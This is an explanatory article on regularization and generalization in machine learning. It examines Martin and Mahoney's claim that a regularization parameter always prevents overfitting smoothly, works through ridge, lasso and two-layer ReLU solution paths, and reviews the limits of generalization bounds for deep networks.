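# Does Regularization Always Prevent Overfitting, and Does It Do So Smoothly? The Case of Deep Networks

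## What is a regularization parameter expected to do?

A machine-learning model such as a neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Regularization is any change to training meant to improve results on new examples rather than match the old ones more closely. Most regularizers have a number, the regularization parameter, that the person training the model can turn up or down. Many people expect that some setting of this parameter will always stop the model from fitting accidents of its training data, and that results will change gradually as the parameter changes. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, described these expectations as a common hope among researchers and practitioners, and argued that this hope is often false for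 neural networks.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Training error is the average loss (the size of the mistake, or simply the share of wrong answers) over the n examples the model trained on:

training error = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Test error is the same average over new examples from the same source. Computing it exactly would take unlimited data, so practitioners estimate it on examples they held back from training. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a finished model does not depend on the held-back examples, so measuring its error on them is an ordinary problem of estimating a mean. The model does depend on its training examples, so training error is a biased estimate of test error, usually too low.

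The generalization gap is test error minus training error. It can be large even when the model fits the training data perfectly. Any ten points with distinct inputs lie on some polynomial with ten coefficients, so that polynomial has zero training error even if the outputs are pure noise. This is overfitting, where the model fits chance features of the training data and its test error is clearly higher than its training error. In underfitting, the model misses the pattern even in the training data, so both errors are high and the gap is small.

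Dive into Deep Learning notes that the best deep models often do far better on training data than on held-back data, and that their users care about the test error. The gap between training and test error matters only as far as it keeps test error high. Once training error reaches zero, the gap equals the test error, so lowering one is the same as lowering the other.

The standard definition of regularization is any change to a learning algorithm meant to lower its error on new data but not its training error. It comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Colorado. Four kinds of regularization are common.

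- A norm penalty adds a cost for large weights to the training loss, usually λ times the sum of their squares, where λ is the regularization strength. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, each step becomes w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇L, so every weight shrinks a little before the data pull on it. Hence the name weight decay. (With other optimizers the penalty and the shrinking are no longer the same thing.)
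- Early stopping ends training before the training loss is fully minimized. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the usual rule, which is to stop once error on held-back data has not improved for some number of epochs, or passes through the training set.
- Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero during training. The textbook Deep Learning with Python puts the usual share between 20% and 50%.
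- Data augmentation places new training samples close to existing ones, for instance slightly shifted images. Course notes from Duke University give the purpose as making predictions less sensitive to small perturbations of the input.

Each regularization method has its own parameter: λ, the number of training steps, the dropout rate, or the size of the shift. The hope applies to all such parameters, though most of the debate concerns λ and stopping time.

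### The hope and the reasons for it

According to Martin and Mahoney, people thinking about noisy data, such as a training set with shuffled pixels or randomized labels, hope that at least one setting of a regularization parameter "will always prevent overfitting", though the model may then underfit severely. They also hope that the generalization gap "will vary smoothly with changes in that regularization parameter".

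They suggested three reasons for its appeal. First, when training minimizes a sum f(x) + λg(x) of a fit term and a penalty, raising λ makes the penalty dominate and so plainly limits the fit. Second, the upper bounds that standard learning theory puts on the gap are smooth, and in certain limits the true quantities are smooth too. Third, it is easier to reason about a limit in which only one quantity grows, such as the amount of data for a fixed model, than about one in which data and model size grow together.

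None of these reasons is foolish. Martin and Mahoney themselves accept that for linear models with a squared penalty, some λ always prevents overfitting, though the model may underfit. They object to extending this intuition to nonlinear networks, where they call it "in many cases simply incorrect".

Martin and Mahoney contrast neural networks with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. Its regularization parameter trades margin width against training mistakes. Suppose it reaches 90% accuracy on a fairly good training set. Its accuracy on new data should then be at most 90%. If 10% of the labels are randomized and the classifier is retrained, it may overfit and still reach a spurious 90% accuracy on the partly randomized training set. Textbooks hold that tuning the regularization parameter can always undo this. Martin and Mahoney say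 training and test accuracy should then both fall to at most about 80%.

The 80% is a rough subtraction, 90 minus 10, but a slightly more careful count gives a similar figure. A classifier that ignored the noise and kept its original rule would agree with about 90% of the untouched labels. Those labels make up 90% of the data, so it would score about 81%, plus chance matches among the randomized labels (up to five points with two classes). The same count applies to test accuracy only if the test labels carry the same noise; against clean test labels, the original rule would still score about 90%. The hope requires training accuracy to fall from its spurious level and no longer overstate how well the tuned machine performs.

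Martin and Mahoney say that deep networks behave differently. In the random-label experiments that prompted their paper, networks fitted the corrupted labels despite regularization, and in their reading only early stopping made a substantial difference.

### Three claims that can come apart

The hope bundles together statements that need different evidence. Write gap(λ) for the generalization gap of the model that training produces at strength λ.

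The *existence claim* is that some λ makes gap(λ) negligible, even if the model then underfits badly. The *smoothness claim* is that a small relative change in λ, say 10%, changes gap(λ) only slightly. This is weaker than smoothness in the strict sense, which concerns derivatives, but it is what a practitioner needs. Because results also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the data, the smoothness claim is best read as a claim about the gap averaged over repeated runs.

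Practitioners usually add a third claim that is not in Martin and Mahoney's wording. This *single-minimum claim* is that test error, rather than the gap, falls to one lowest point and then rises as the parameter moves from too little regularization to too much. *Plotting Validation Curves*, an example in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, trains a support vector machine to tell two handwritten digits apart at five values of gamma, which controls how finely the boundary can bend. Training and validation accuracy are both poor at low gamma and both good at middle values, but only training accuracy is good at high gamma.

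Deep Learning with Python makes the same claim about training time, the parameter that early stopping controls. Validation performance improves, peaks and then declines, and the book calls this pattern "universal" across models and datasets. But in one of its own examples, a simple logistic regression on images of handwritten digits reaches a validation loss of 0.26 and stays there through 20 epochs, while a network with two layers of 128 units starts overfitting after eight. The book explains that the first model has too little capacity to overfit, which is reasonable but means that the pattern depends on the model.

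Any of the three claims can hold while another fails. If a network's gap is 30 percentage points at every λ up to 0.01, and beyond that value the network learns nothing and gives the same answer to every input, the gap drops to about zero. The existence claim then holds, but the smoothness claim fails at 0.01. If a regularizer has no effect at all, the gap stays at 30 points throughout, so the curve is smooth but no setting prevents overfitting. A test error curve that falls, rises and falls again without a break is smooth but has no single minimum. A curve can also have a single minimum with an abrupt jump right beside it, which makes tuning difficult.

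A network that gives the same answer to every input is a null model. It cannot overfit to any serious degree, because its training and test errors are both the error of a constant guess and differ only by the luck of the sample. A large enough penalty on all the weights would seem to force a network into this state, so for weight decay the bare existence claim looks hard to deny. (Dropout at its usual rates has no such end point.) But the claim promises little, since nobody trains a model to get a constant. *Improving Generalization*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, advises checking first that a model beats a naive baseline, such as always predicting the mean of the training targets, because a model that does not is not learning. A useful version of the existence claim would add that the model at the chosen λ passes this check.

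### What tuning takes for granted

People rarely see the whole curve of error against λ. They train at a few values, compare the results on a validation set (data held back for such choices) and take the best. Sweeps are short because every further value requires another training run and because, as Deep Learning with Python warns, repeated tuning leaks information about the validation set into the model. The five gamma values in the scikit-learn example run from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, each about 18 times the one before. The line between neighbouring points on the plot is an assumption. If the gap jumps between two of these values, or test error dips a second time there, the sweep will miss it.

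There is decent evidence that the assumption is safe close to the best setting. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, studied validation error as a function of all the training settings at once. At the best setting x* the slope is zero, so a standard Taylor expansion gives

g(x) ≈ y* + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*)

where g is the average error at setting x, y* the best achievable average and H the matrix of second derivatives. This is a bowl. If the bowl is a good description, the best scores from randomly chosen settings must follow a particular distribution, and the researchers checked for it with 1,024 training runs in each of three cases: pretraining a language model with 33 million parameters, fine-tuning a larger language model, and training an image classifier. The fit was close in all three. Weight decay was among the settings they varied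 in the first and the last.

Inside the bowl a short sweep is informative, since three noise-free points determine a parabola. But the bowl covered a third to a half of the search space, and Lourie and colleagues describe the whole surface as complex. Their test is also indirect, because it uses the distribution of scores rather than comparing neighbouring values of λ, and it concerns validation error, not the gap. It supports something like the single-minimum claim near a good setting but does not establish the behaviour farther out.

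A sweep also holds other settings fixed. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, cautions that a sweep's conclusions may not be valid for other values of those settings. For large models, the most important of these settings is model size, because a full sweep takes too much compute and people reuse a value of λ from a smaller run.

The customary weight decay of 0.1 can be far too low for language models trained repeatedly on limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens (word pieces), tuning weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately at each size. The best weight decay was 0.8 at 150 million parameters, 1.6 at 300 million, and 3.2 at both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than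 the 600-million one, even after learning rate and epochs were tuned. With tuned weight decay, loss fell steadily with size. The search relied on the single-minimum claim, because it stopped when no step up or down in any one setting helped, and such a point is guaranteed to be the best overall only if there is no other minimum.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the benefit of stronger weight decay in a similar setting. They modelled the extra loss from repeating data as P · R · N/U, where R is the number of additional epochs, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted coefficient. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. This agrees with the expectation that stronger regularization reduces overfitting, but two values cannot show whether the reduction is smooth, because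 a gradual decline and a sudden drop somewhere between 0.1 and 1.0 would give the same result.

Researchers don't yet know whether a rule can predict the right λ for a larger model. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) took an existing scheme for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width, and showed that the best learning rate under this scheme stays the same as the network gets wider. Settings can therefore be tuned on a small model and copied to a large one. Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model and copied to a larger one beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The paper lists weight decay and dropout among the settings that do *not* carry over. Its method mainly concerns training loss, while the best amount of regularization also depends on the gap between training and test loss. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay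 Tuning* (2025) reports a rule under which the best weight decay does carry over between widths. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that transfer becomes less robust with weight decay, probably because researchers don't yet understand well how to scale weight decay when the data grow along with the model.

The most recent results are mixed on whether weight decay settings that work on small models also work on larger ones. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) studies language models trained with the Muon optimizer. At 162 million and 405 million parameters, every constant weight decay tested beat no decay. At 1.4 billion, only the two smallest values did, and only slightly. But a schedule chosen at 162 million parameters, with λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of training and none afterwards,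 worked at 1.4 billion without retuning. Its loss was 0.0264 nats lower than that of the best constant value tried at that size.

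## Why is the expectation right for linear and convex models?

Martin and Mahoney's first reason for the hope was the optimization view. Training minimizes f(x) + λg(x), where x is the weights, f is the training loss and g is the penalty, so raising λ makes the penalty dominate. For linear and convex models, this reasoning leads to theorems. But its steps rest on different assumptions, and some of the steps hold for any model.

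### What a larger λ does to the best solution

Take two strengths, λ₁ < λ₂. Let x₁ be a global minimizer (a solution that no other beats) at λ₁, and x₂ one at λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own strength:

f(x₁) + λ₁g(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) + λ₁g(x₂)

f(x₂) + λ₂g(x₂) ≤ f(x₁) + λ₂g(x₁)

Adding the two lines cancels every f, and the rest rearranges to (λ₂ − λ₁)(g(x₂) − g(x₁)) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, g(x₂) ≤ g(x₁), so a larger λ never raises the penalty term. Putting that back into the first line gives f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂), so a larger λ never lowers the training loss. The argument doesn't use convexity, so it also covers a deep network, provided that x₁ and x₂ are global minimizers.

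This argument gives the direction of change but not the size of the steps. Suppose only two solutions exist, one that memorizes the training data (f = 0, g = 1) and one that ignores its input (f = 1, g = 0). Their costs, f + λg, are λ and 1, so the memorizing solution is better when λ < 1 and the constant one is better when λ > 1. The lowest achievable cost is the smaller of λ and 1, which is continuous with a kink at λ = 1, but the solution and its generalization gap both jump there.

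Ito and Takeuchi (2009) proved the general version in *The minimum value function for the Tikhonov regularization and its applications*. For any fixed x, the cost f(x) + λg(x) is a straight line in λ with slope g(x). The best achievable cost F(λ) is the lower edge of all these lines, so it is concave and continuous, however irregular f may be. Where F is differentiable, its slope equals the penalty term of the minimizer. At a kink, two minimizers with different penalty terms have the same cost. F has at most countably many kinks, so almost every λ is free of them. Kinks still matter when tuning a model, because a single one can separate a solution that overfits from one that has learned nothing.

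### Why convexity removes the jumps

A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph runs above the graph. Such a function can't have two minimizers, because the point halfway between them would be lower still. A training loss is often convex but not strictly convex. For example, a linear model with more weights than examples can fit the data equally well in infinitely many ways. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to add a strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights. By its uniqueness result, the sum of a convex fit term and a strictly convex penalty has exactly one minimizer.

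The minimizer changes continuously with λ because it is unique. As λ approaches some λ₀ > 0, the penalty keeps the minimizers within a bounded region, so they must cluster around at least one point. Because F is continuous, any such point minimizes the cost at λ₀. Only one point does, so the minimizers converge to it.

For a squared penalty and a twice-differentiable f, one can also bound how fast the solution moves. The minimizer satisfies ∇f(x) + 2λx = 0, and differentiating this with respect to λ gives

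(H + 2λI) dx/dλ = −2x

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If f is convex, H has no negative eigenvalues, so H + 2λI stretches every vector by a factor of at least 2λ. The length of dx/dλ is then at most the length of x divided by λ, and raising λ by 10% moves the weights by less than 10% of their length. Linear and logistic regression both qualify.

A neural network can depart from this behavior because its H in the same equation can have negative eigenvalues. If one of them comes close to −2λ, a small change in λ can move the weights a long way. The global minimizer can also switch to a distant solution even when no eigenvalue is near −2λ, as in the example with two solutions.

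### Ridge regression, worked through

Ridge regression is linear regression with a squared penalty. It minimizes ‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖², where A has one row for each training example and b holds the labels. The solution is

x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀb

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the inverse of AᵀA + λI exists for every λ > 0, even when the model has more weights than examples and AᵀA has no inverse. (Martin and Mahoney print λ in the objective but λ² in the solution, which should also have λ for the objective as written.)

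The singular value decomposition splits A into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value d that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. Ordinary least squares projects the labels onto these directions. Ridge regression then multiplies the component along each direction by d²/(d² + λ), as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives. This leaves the component almost unchanged where d² is far above λ and shrinks it nearly to zero where d² is far below λ. A single decomposition therefore gives the solution at every λ, so computing the whole path takes little computation, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains.

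These factors also determine the gap. Suppose each label is a fixed true value plus independent noise of variance σ², and the test set has the same inputs with fresh noise. Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, start from a theorem of the statistician Bradley Efron, by which the expected gap is (2/n) Σ cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for example i and yᵢ its training label. Expanding the two squared errors shows why. Every term cancels except the one that arises because predictions correlate with the noise in the training labels but not with fresh noise. Ridge predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so the covariances add up to σ² times the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of the shrinkage factors:

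expected gap = (2σ²/n) Σ d²/(d² + λ)

Statisticians call the sum the effective degrees of freedom. The table shows it for three directions with d² = 100, 1 and 0.01, assuming σ² = 1 and n = 20.

| λ | Factor for d² = 100 | Factor for d² = 1 | Factor for d² = 0.01 | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
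| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

For ridge regression with fixed inputs, the gap provably falls steadily as λ increases, without any abrupt drop. Plotted against the logarithm of λ, each factor follows an S-shaped curve whose slope is never steeper than 1/4. A 10% change in λ therefore changes each factor by at most about 0.024, and the whole gap by at most about 2.4% of its value at λ = 0.

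Truncated singular value decomposition is the discrete counterpart of ridge regression. It sets the factor to 1 for the k directions with the largest singular values and discards the rest by setting their factors to 0. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes least squares, ridge regression and this truncation as a single formula with three choices of factor. With the numbers above, the gap is 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 or 0 for k = 3, 2, 1 or 0. Each discarded direction lowers the gap by 2σ²/n, so it falls in steps, but with thousands of examples each step is tiny. As with ridge regression, some setting always removes the gap.

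None of this shows that test error has only one minimum. Test error is training error plus the gap between them. As regularization increases, training error rises and the gap falls, and the sum of a rising quantity and a falling one can have several minima. Even in ridge regression, test error can have two minima when it is measured on new inputs rather than the training inputs.

### Convex models whose gap grows with λ

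Kaufman and Rosset showed that for some common convex methods, unlike ridge, more regularization can widen the gap between training and test error. One such method is the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets some weights exactly to zero. Its effective degrees of freedom are the expected number of nonzero weights, and raising λ can add a variable to the model as well as remove one. In 5,000 simulations of their example, which had three variables and 1,001 observations, the gap was larger at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1. Training error was also higher at λ = 0.5, so test error must have been higher too.

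Even ridge regression loses the guarantee if the user fixes a cap on the length of the weight vector instead of λ. On any one dataset, each λ gives the same solution as some cap, but that cap depends on the noise in the dataset, so fixing the cap and fixing λ give different averages over datasets. Kaufman and Rosset give an example with two observations of unequal noise. As they loosened the cap from 1 to 10, the expected gap rose until the cap reached about 2.4, then fell. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but they consider the lasso example realistic.

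A weaker guarantee does hold. If the noise is normal with equal variance, restricting the predictions of a linear regression to a convex set never makes the expected gap larger than with no restriction. An example from Kaufman and Rosset shows why the set has to be convex. They consider a quantity whose true value is 0, observed with noise of standard deviation 0.1. An unrestricted fit returns the observation itself, and its expected gap in their setup is 0.01. A model that can return only −1 or +1 returns whichever is nearer to the observation, so even slight noise determines which of the two distant values it returns, and the expected gap rises to about 0.08.

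### The limit of large λ

If the gap need not shrink steadily, does it at least vanish in the end? Suppose the training loss is never negative and the penalty is zero when all weights are zero. The minimizer x at strength λ costs no more than the all-zero solution, so f(x) + λg(x) ≤ f(0), and therefore

g(x) ≤ f(0)/λ

The limit of large λ doesn't depend on convexity either. Take a network that sorts images into ten classes, trained with cross-entropy loss and a squared penalty on every weight. With all weights at zero, it gives each class probability 1/10, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The minimizer's total loss, including the penalty, can't be higher than that, so at λ = 100 its squared weights sum to at most 0.023. As λ grows further, the weights approach zero and the network approaches the null model.

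Hoeffding's inequality shows how small the null model's gap is. For a classification rule fixed before anyone looks at the data, it bounds the probability that the error rate on n examples differs from the true rate by more than δ:

Pr(difference > δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples, a difference of more than two percentage points has a probability below 0.1%. Martin and Mahoney note that this inequality does not apply to a trained model, because training chooses the rule using the same data. Their objection does not apply to a constant fixed in advance.

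Many models leave the intercept, a constant term, unpenalized, so training still fits it to the data. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) counts the intercept as one effective degree of freedom that no penalty removes. As the penalty grows, the expected gap therefore levels off at 2σ²/n instead of zero. For σ² = 1, that is 0.1 with 20 examples, which is not negligible, but 0.0002 with 10,000.

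So the bare existence claim is almost trivially true wherever this bound applies. Martin and Mahoney wrote that for nonlinear systems such as neural networks there is "simply no reason to expect this to be true". The bound is such a reason, and it covers any network whose penalty falls on all its weights. Their scepticism is better aimed at the assumptions behind the argument. A deep network can break each of these:

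- Training finds a global minimum. The comparison between λ₁ and λ₂ depends on this. The bound needs less, only that training ends at a cost no higher than that of the all-zero network. Training a deep network guarantees neither, since it may stop early or settle at a solution that is not the best available.
- The minimizer is unique. Without this, the solution can jump as λ changes, and in networks with several layers the penalty itself can produce such jumps.
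- The penalty restricts the function and not just the weights. In networks with normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, shrinking the weights can leave the function unchanged.

### When the path is continuous for a two-layer network

*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) gives the most exact results on how these assumptions carry over to neural networks. It covers networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which outputs max(0, w·z) for input z and weight vector w. The network's output is a weighted sum of these values. Mishkin and Pilanci had a practical motive, since a jump in the solution can cause a sweep over λ to miss the best value.

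Without a penalty, the weights of such a network are never unique, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by t and dividing its output weight by t leaves the function unchanged. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) points out that the weights can therefore be arbitrarily large. Weight decay removes this freedom. For a given product of the input weights' length and the output weight's size, the sum of squares is smallest when the two are equal. Half the sum of squares then equals the product, so the penalty acts on the neuron's whole contribution.

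Building on earlier work by Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, Mishkin and Pilanci then turn training into a convex problem. On a fixed training set, each neuron is active on some examples and inactive on the others, and only finitely many of these patterns are possible. Within one pattern, the neuron is linear. They therefore replace the network with a linear model that has separate blocks of weights for each pattern, add constraints that keep each block consistent with its pattern, and penalize the sum of the blocks' lengths. If the network has at least m* neurons, where m* is at most the number of training examples plus one, this convex problem has the same minimum as the original, and its solutions can be converted back into optimal networks.

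Below the threshold, the solution can jump. The proof uses a single neuron and two training examples, an input of −100 with label 1 and an input of 1 with label 10. The neuron can be active on only one of them. At small λ it fits the second, because missing a label of 10 adds more to the loss. But fitting the input of 1 requires a large weight, and above λ = 100/11, about 9.1, fitting the first example gives a lower regularized loss. (The paper puts the jump at about 9.9 because of an algebra error that does not affect the conclusion.) At the jump, the prediction for the input of 1 drops from 0.91 to 0, and the prediction for −100 rises from 0 to 0.91. Training loss, measured as half the squared error, rises from 41.8 to 50.0, consistent with the comparison argument. With a second neuron, each neuron fits one example and the jump disappears. The predictions then fall linearly to zero, at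 λ = 10 for the input of 1 and at λ = 100 for the input of −100.

Mishkin and Pilanci prove that, above the threshold, the optimal predictions of gated ReLU networks on the training data are continuous at every λ > 0. In this variant, a separate vector determines when each neuron is active. For both gated and standard ReLU networks, they prove that the weights are also continuous on any interval of λ where the solution is unique, apart from reordering neurons or splitting one into several parallel copies. Enough width can therefore restore some of the continuity lost to nonconvexity. But these results concern global minima. The solutions where training can stop correspond to convex problems that use only some of the activation patterns, and the theorems don't guarantee that training keeps to the same subset of patterns as λ changes.

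Uniqueness matters for test error. At a given λ > 0, all optimal networks above the threshold make the same training predictions and have the same sum of squared weights, but they can disagree on new inputs. Mishkin and Pilanci searched among the optimal networks for ten small classification datasets. On four of them, the best and worst networks they found differed in test accuracy by 20 points or more. On a dataset about horses with colic, test accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%. One of their searches used the test data, so a practitioner would be unlikely to find the best of these networks. But because the training errors are identical, the gap varies by as much as the test error does. In such a case λ does not determine the gap, even if training reaches a global minimum.

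## Do smooth generalization bounds show that the gap itself is smooth?

Martin and Mahoney's second reason for the hope is that learning theory puts smooth upper bounds on the generalization gap. Such a bound is a formula that the gap stays below with high probability over the draw of the training data. A smooth bound doesn't imply that the gap itself is smooth, as the simplest bound shows.

### The simplest bound, step by step

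A hypothesis is a function that a model can represent, and the hypothesis class F is the set of all such functions. Suppose F is finite and training finds a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on n independent examples. How large can that hypothesis's test error be?

Take a single hypothesis with test error ε. It gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). At most |F| hypotheses have a test error of ε or more, so the probability that any of them fits all the training data is at most |F|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in F that fits the training data has

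test error ≤ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/n

Training error is zero here, so the formula bounds the gap as well. A classifier with 1,000 weights, each −1 or +1, allows at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. For δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.35 with 2,000 examples and 0.07 with 10,000. With 500 examples it is 1.40, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

For hypotheses that make some training mistakes, the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of at most √((ln|F| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)), or 0.19 with 10,000 examples. The bound holds for every hypothesis at once (a property called uniform convergence), so it still holds when training picks the hypothesis using the same data.

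Most models have infinitely many hypotheses, and for these the theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaces ln|F| with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen, so d = 3. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the gap is d/n if some hypothesis in the class is perfect and √(d/n) otherwise. Martin and Mahoney point out that d is the only problem-specific quantity in these bounds, so they don't depend on the true rule, the distribution of the inputs or the training algorithm.

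### A smooth ceiling over a jump

None of these formulas contains λ, but λ can affect their values by limiting the size of the weights. As shown earlier, with a squared penalty, the sum of squared weights at the best solution is at most f(0)/λ. For linear classifiers, a standard bound on the gap is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by √n, if examples classified by less than a fixed margin count as training mistakes. Combining the two gives a bound proportional to 1/√(λn). Raising λ by 10% lowers this bound by about 5%, and the bound goes to zero as λ grows, which supports the existence claim.

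A smooth upper bound on a quantity does not make the quantity smooth, as Martin and Mahoney note, so a smooth generalization bound doesn't support the smoothness claim. In the earlier example, the gap drops from 30 points to zero at λ = 0.01. A bound of 0.05/√λ would be correct at every λ, but it falls gradually from 0.51 to 0.49 around λ = 0.01 and so doesn't show the drop.

A bound does limit how far the gap can jump. If the gap always lies between 0 and 0.02, it can't jump by more than 0.02, which few practitioners would notice. So if smooth bounds were also small, they would be decent evidence for something close to the smoothness claim.

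### What the single limit hides

Martin and Mahoney's third reason was that a limit is easier to reason about when only one quantity grows. In the usual theory, the hypothesis class stays fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity. Each hypothesis's training error then converges to its test error by the law of large numbers, and the bounds above shrink to zero for any data distribution.

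This limit can miss a jump at a particular ratio of data to model size. Suppose a model with N weights has a test error of 0.3 until it has two examples per weight, and almost none after that. For N = 1,000, the drop comes at 2,000 examples, where the finite-class bound is 0.35, so the bound allows the drop. If n grows while N stays fixed, the limit describes only what happens far beyond 2,000 examples, where the error is already low. The drop may also look gradual in a model of fixed size, because it comes a little earlier on some datasets than on others, and it may sharpen only as N increases. To find the jump, n and N must grow together at a fixed ratio, as in the thermodynamic limit in physics. Martin and Mahoney consider this approach closer to practice, since people train larger networks when they have more data.

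The finite-class derivation also discards the information that would reveal a drop. It treats every hypothesis with test error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. But a hypothesis with error 0.1 fits all of 100 random examples about once in 40,000 draws, while one with error 0.5 does so less than once in 10³⁰. The shape of the true curve depends on how many hypotheses there are at each level of error, and the bound uses only their total number.

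### Why the classical bounds are too large for deep networks

A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^16,000,000 hypotheses. With 50,000 training examples, the finite-class bound on its error rate is about 222. The VC bound is no better, because large networks can fit even random labels on a whole training set, which suggests that d is at least about n. The essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* points out that VC results, taken at face value, would rule out useful predictions from any network with even 100,000 parameters.

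After 2016, many researchers therefore tried bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained each network one example at a time until it correctly classified 99% of its training data by a wide margin. As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, with ten times the data, test error would fall by almost two thirds while the bounds would become at least nearly five times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but these results show that the trend in such a bound can't be used to infer the trend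 in the gap.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. In their example, each input has a short signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part with D random coordinates, where D is far larger than n. After one gradient step from zero, a linear classifier's signal weights point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label of +1 or −1.

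The classifier is right when its output times the label is positive. With their choice of scales, this product works out as follows:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D), or 0.32 if D = 10,000n, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example, the classifier has stored that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
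- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the stored noise subtracts 32. The total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

The classifier has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in a noise-reversed copy of its training set. Because the noise is symmetric, that copy is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so it can't exclude all the reversed copies. It must therefore cover a case where the error on a dataset is 1 and the test error is near 0, which makes the bound close to 1 even though the actual gap between training and test error is close to 0. The bound stays close to 1 even if the class is restricted to classifiers that training produces, all of which have low test error.

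Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar failure in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. Test error fell as the data grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them, even though the new dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original. The boundary between the classes bulged around each training point but was accurate elsewhere.

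This doesn't contradict the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for a problem to be learnable in general and still not account for how one algorithm performs on one distribution. The proof also concerns bounds on the absolute difference between training and test error, so it might not apply to a bound on test error alone. According to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a follow-up to the essay on VC bounds, attempts to find such a bound have had little practical success.

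More importantly, Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay, so their result leaves open whether useful bounds exist at large λ. It shows that without a penalty, even the best possible uniform convergence bound can be so loose that it rules out almost no jump in the gap.

### Wilson's reply: charge for the solution, not the class

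Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already accounts for much of this behaviour. He starts from a bound that replaces the size of the class with a prior P(h), a weight assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

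The proof again applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis and adds up the failure probabilities, but it allows hypothesis h a failure probability of P(h)δ instead of dividing δ equally. With equal weights, the penalty term is ln|F| again. PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a distribution over hypotheses, with a penalty that measures how far that distribution is from the prior.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this reasoning to language model prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. If they all get equal weight, the bound on the gap with 200 examples is about 1.6, which is useless. A prior that favours plausible prompts can make the bound much smaller.

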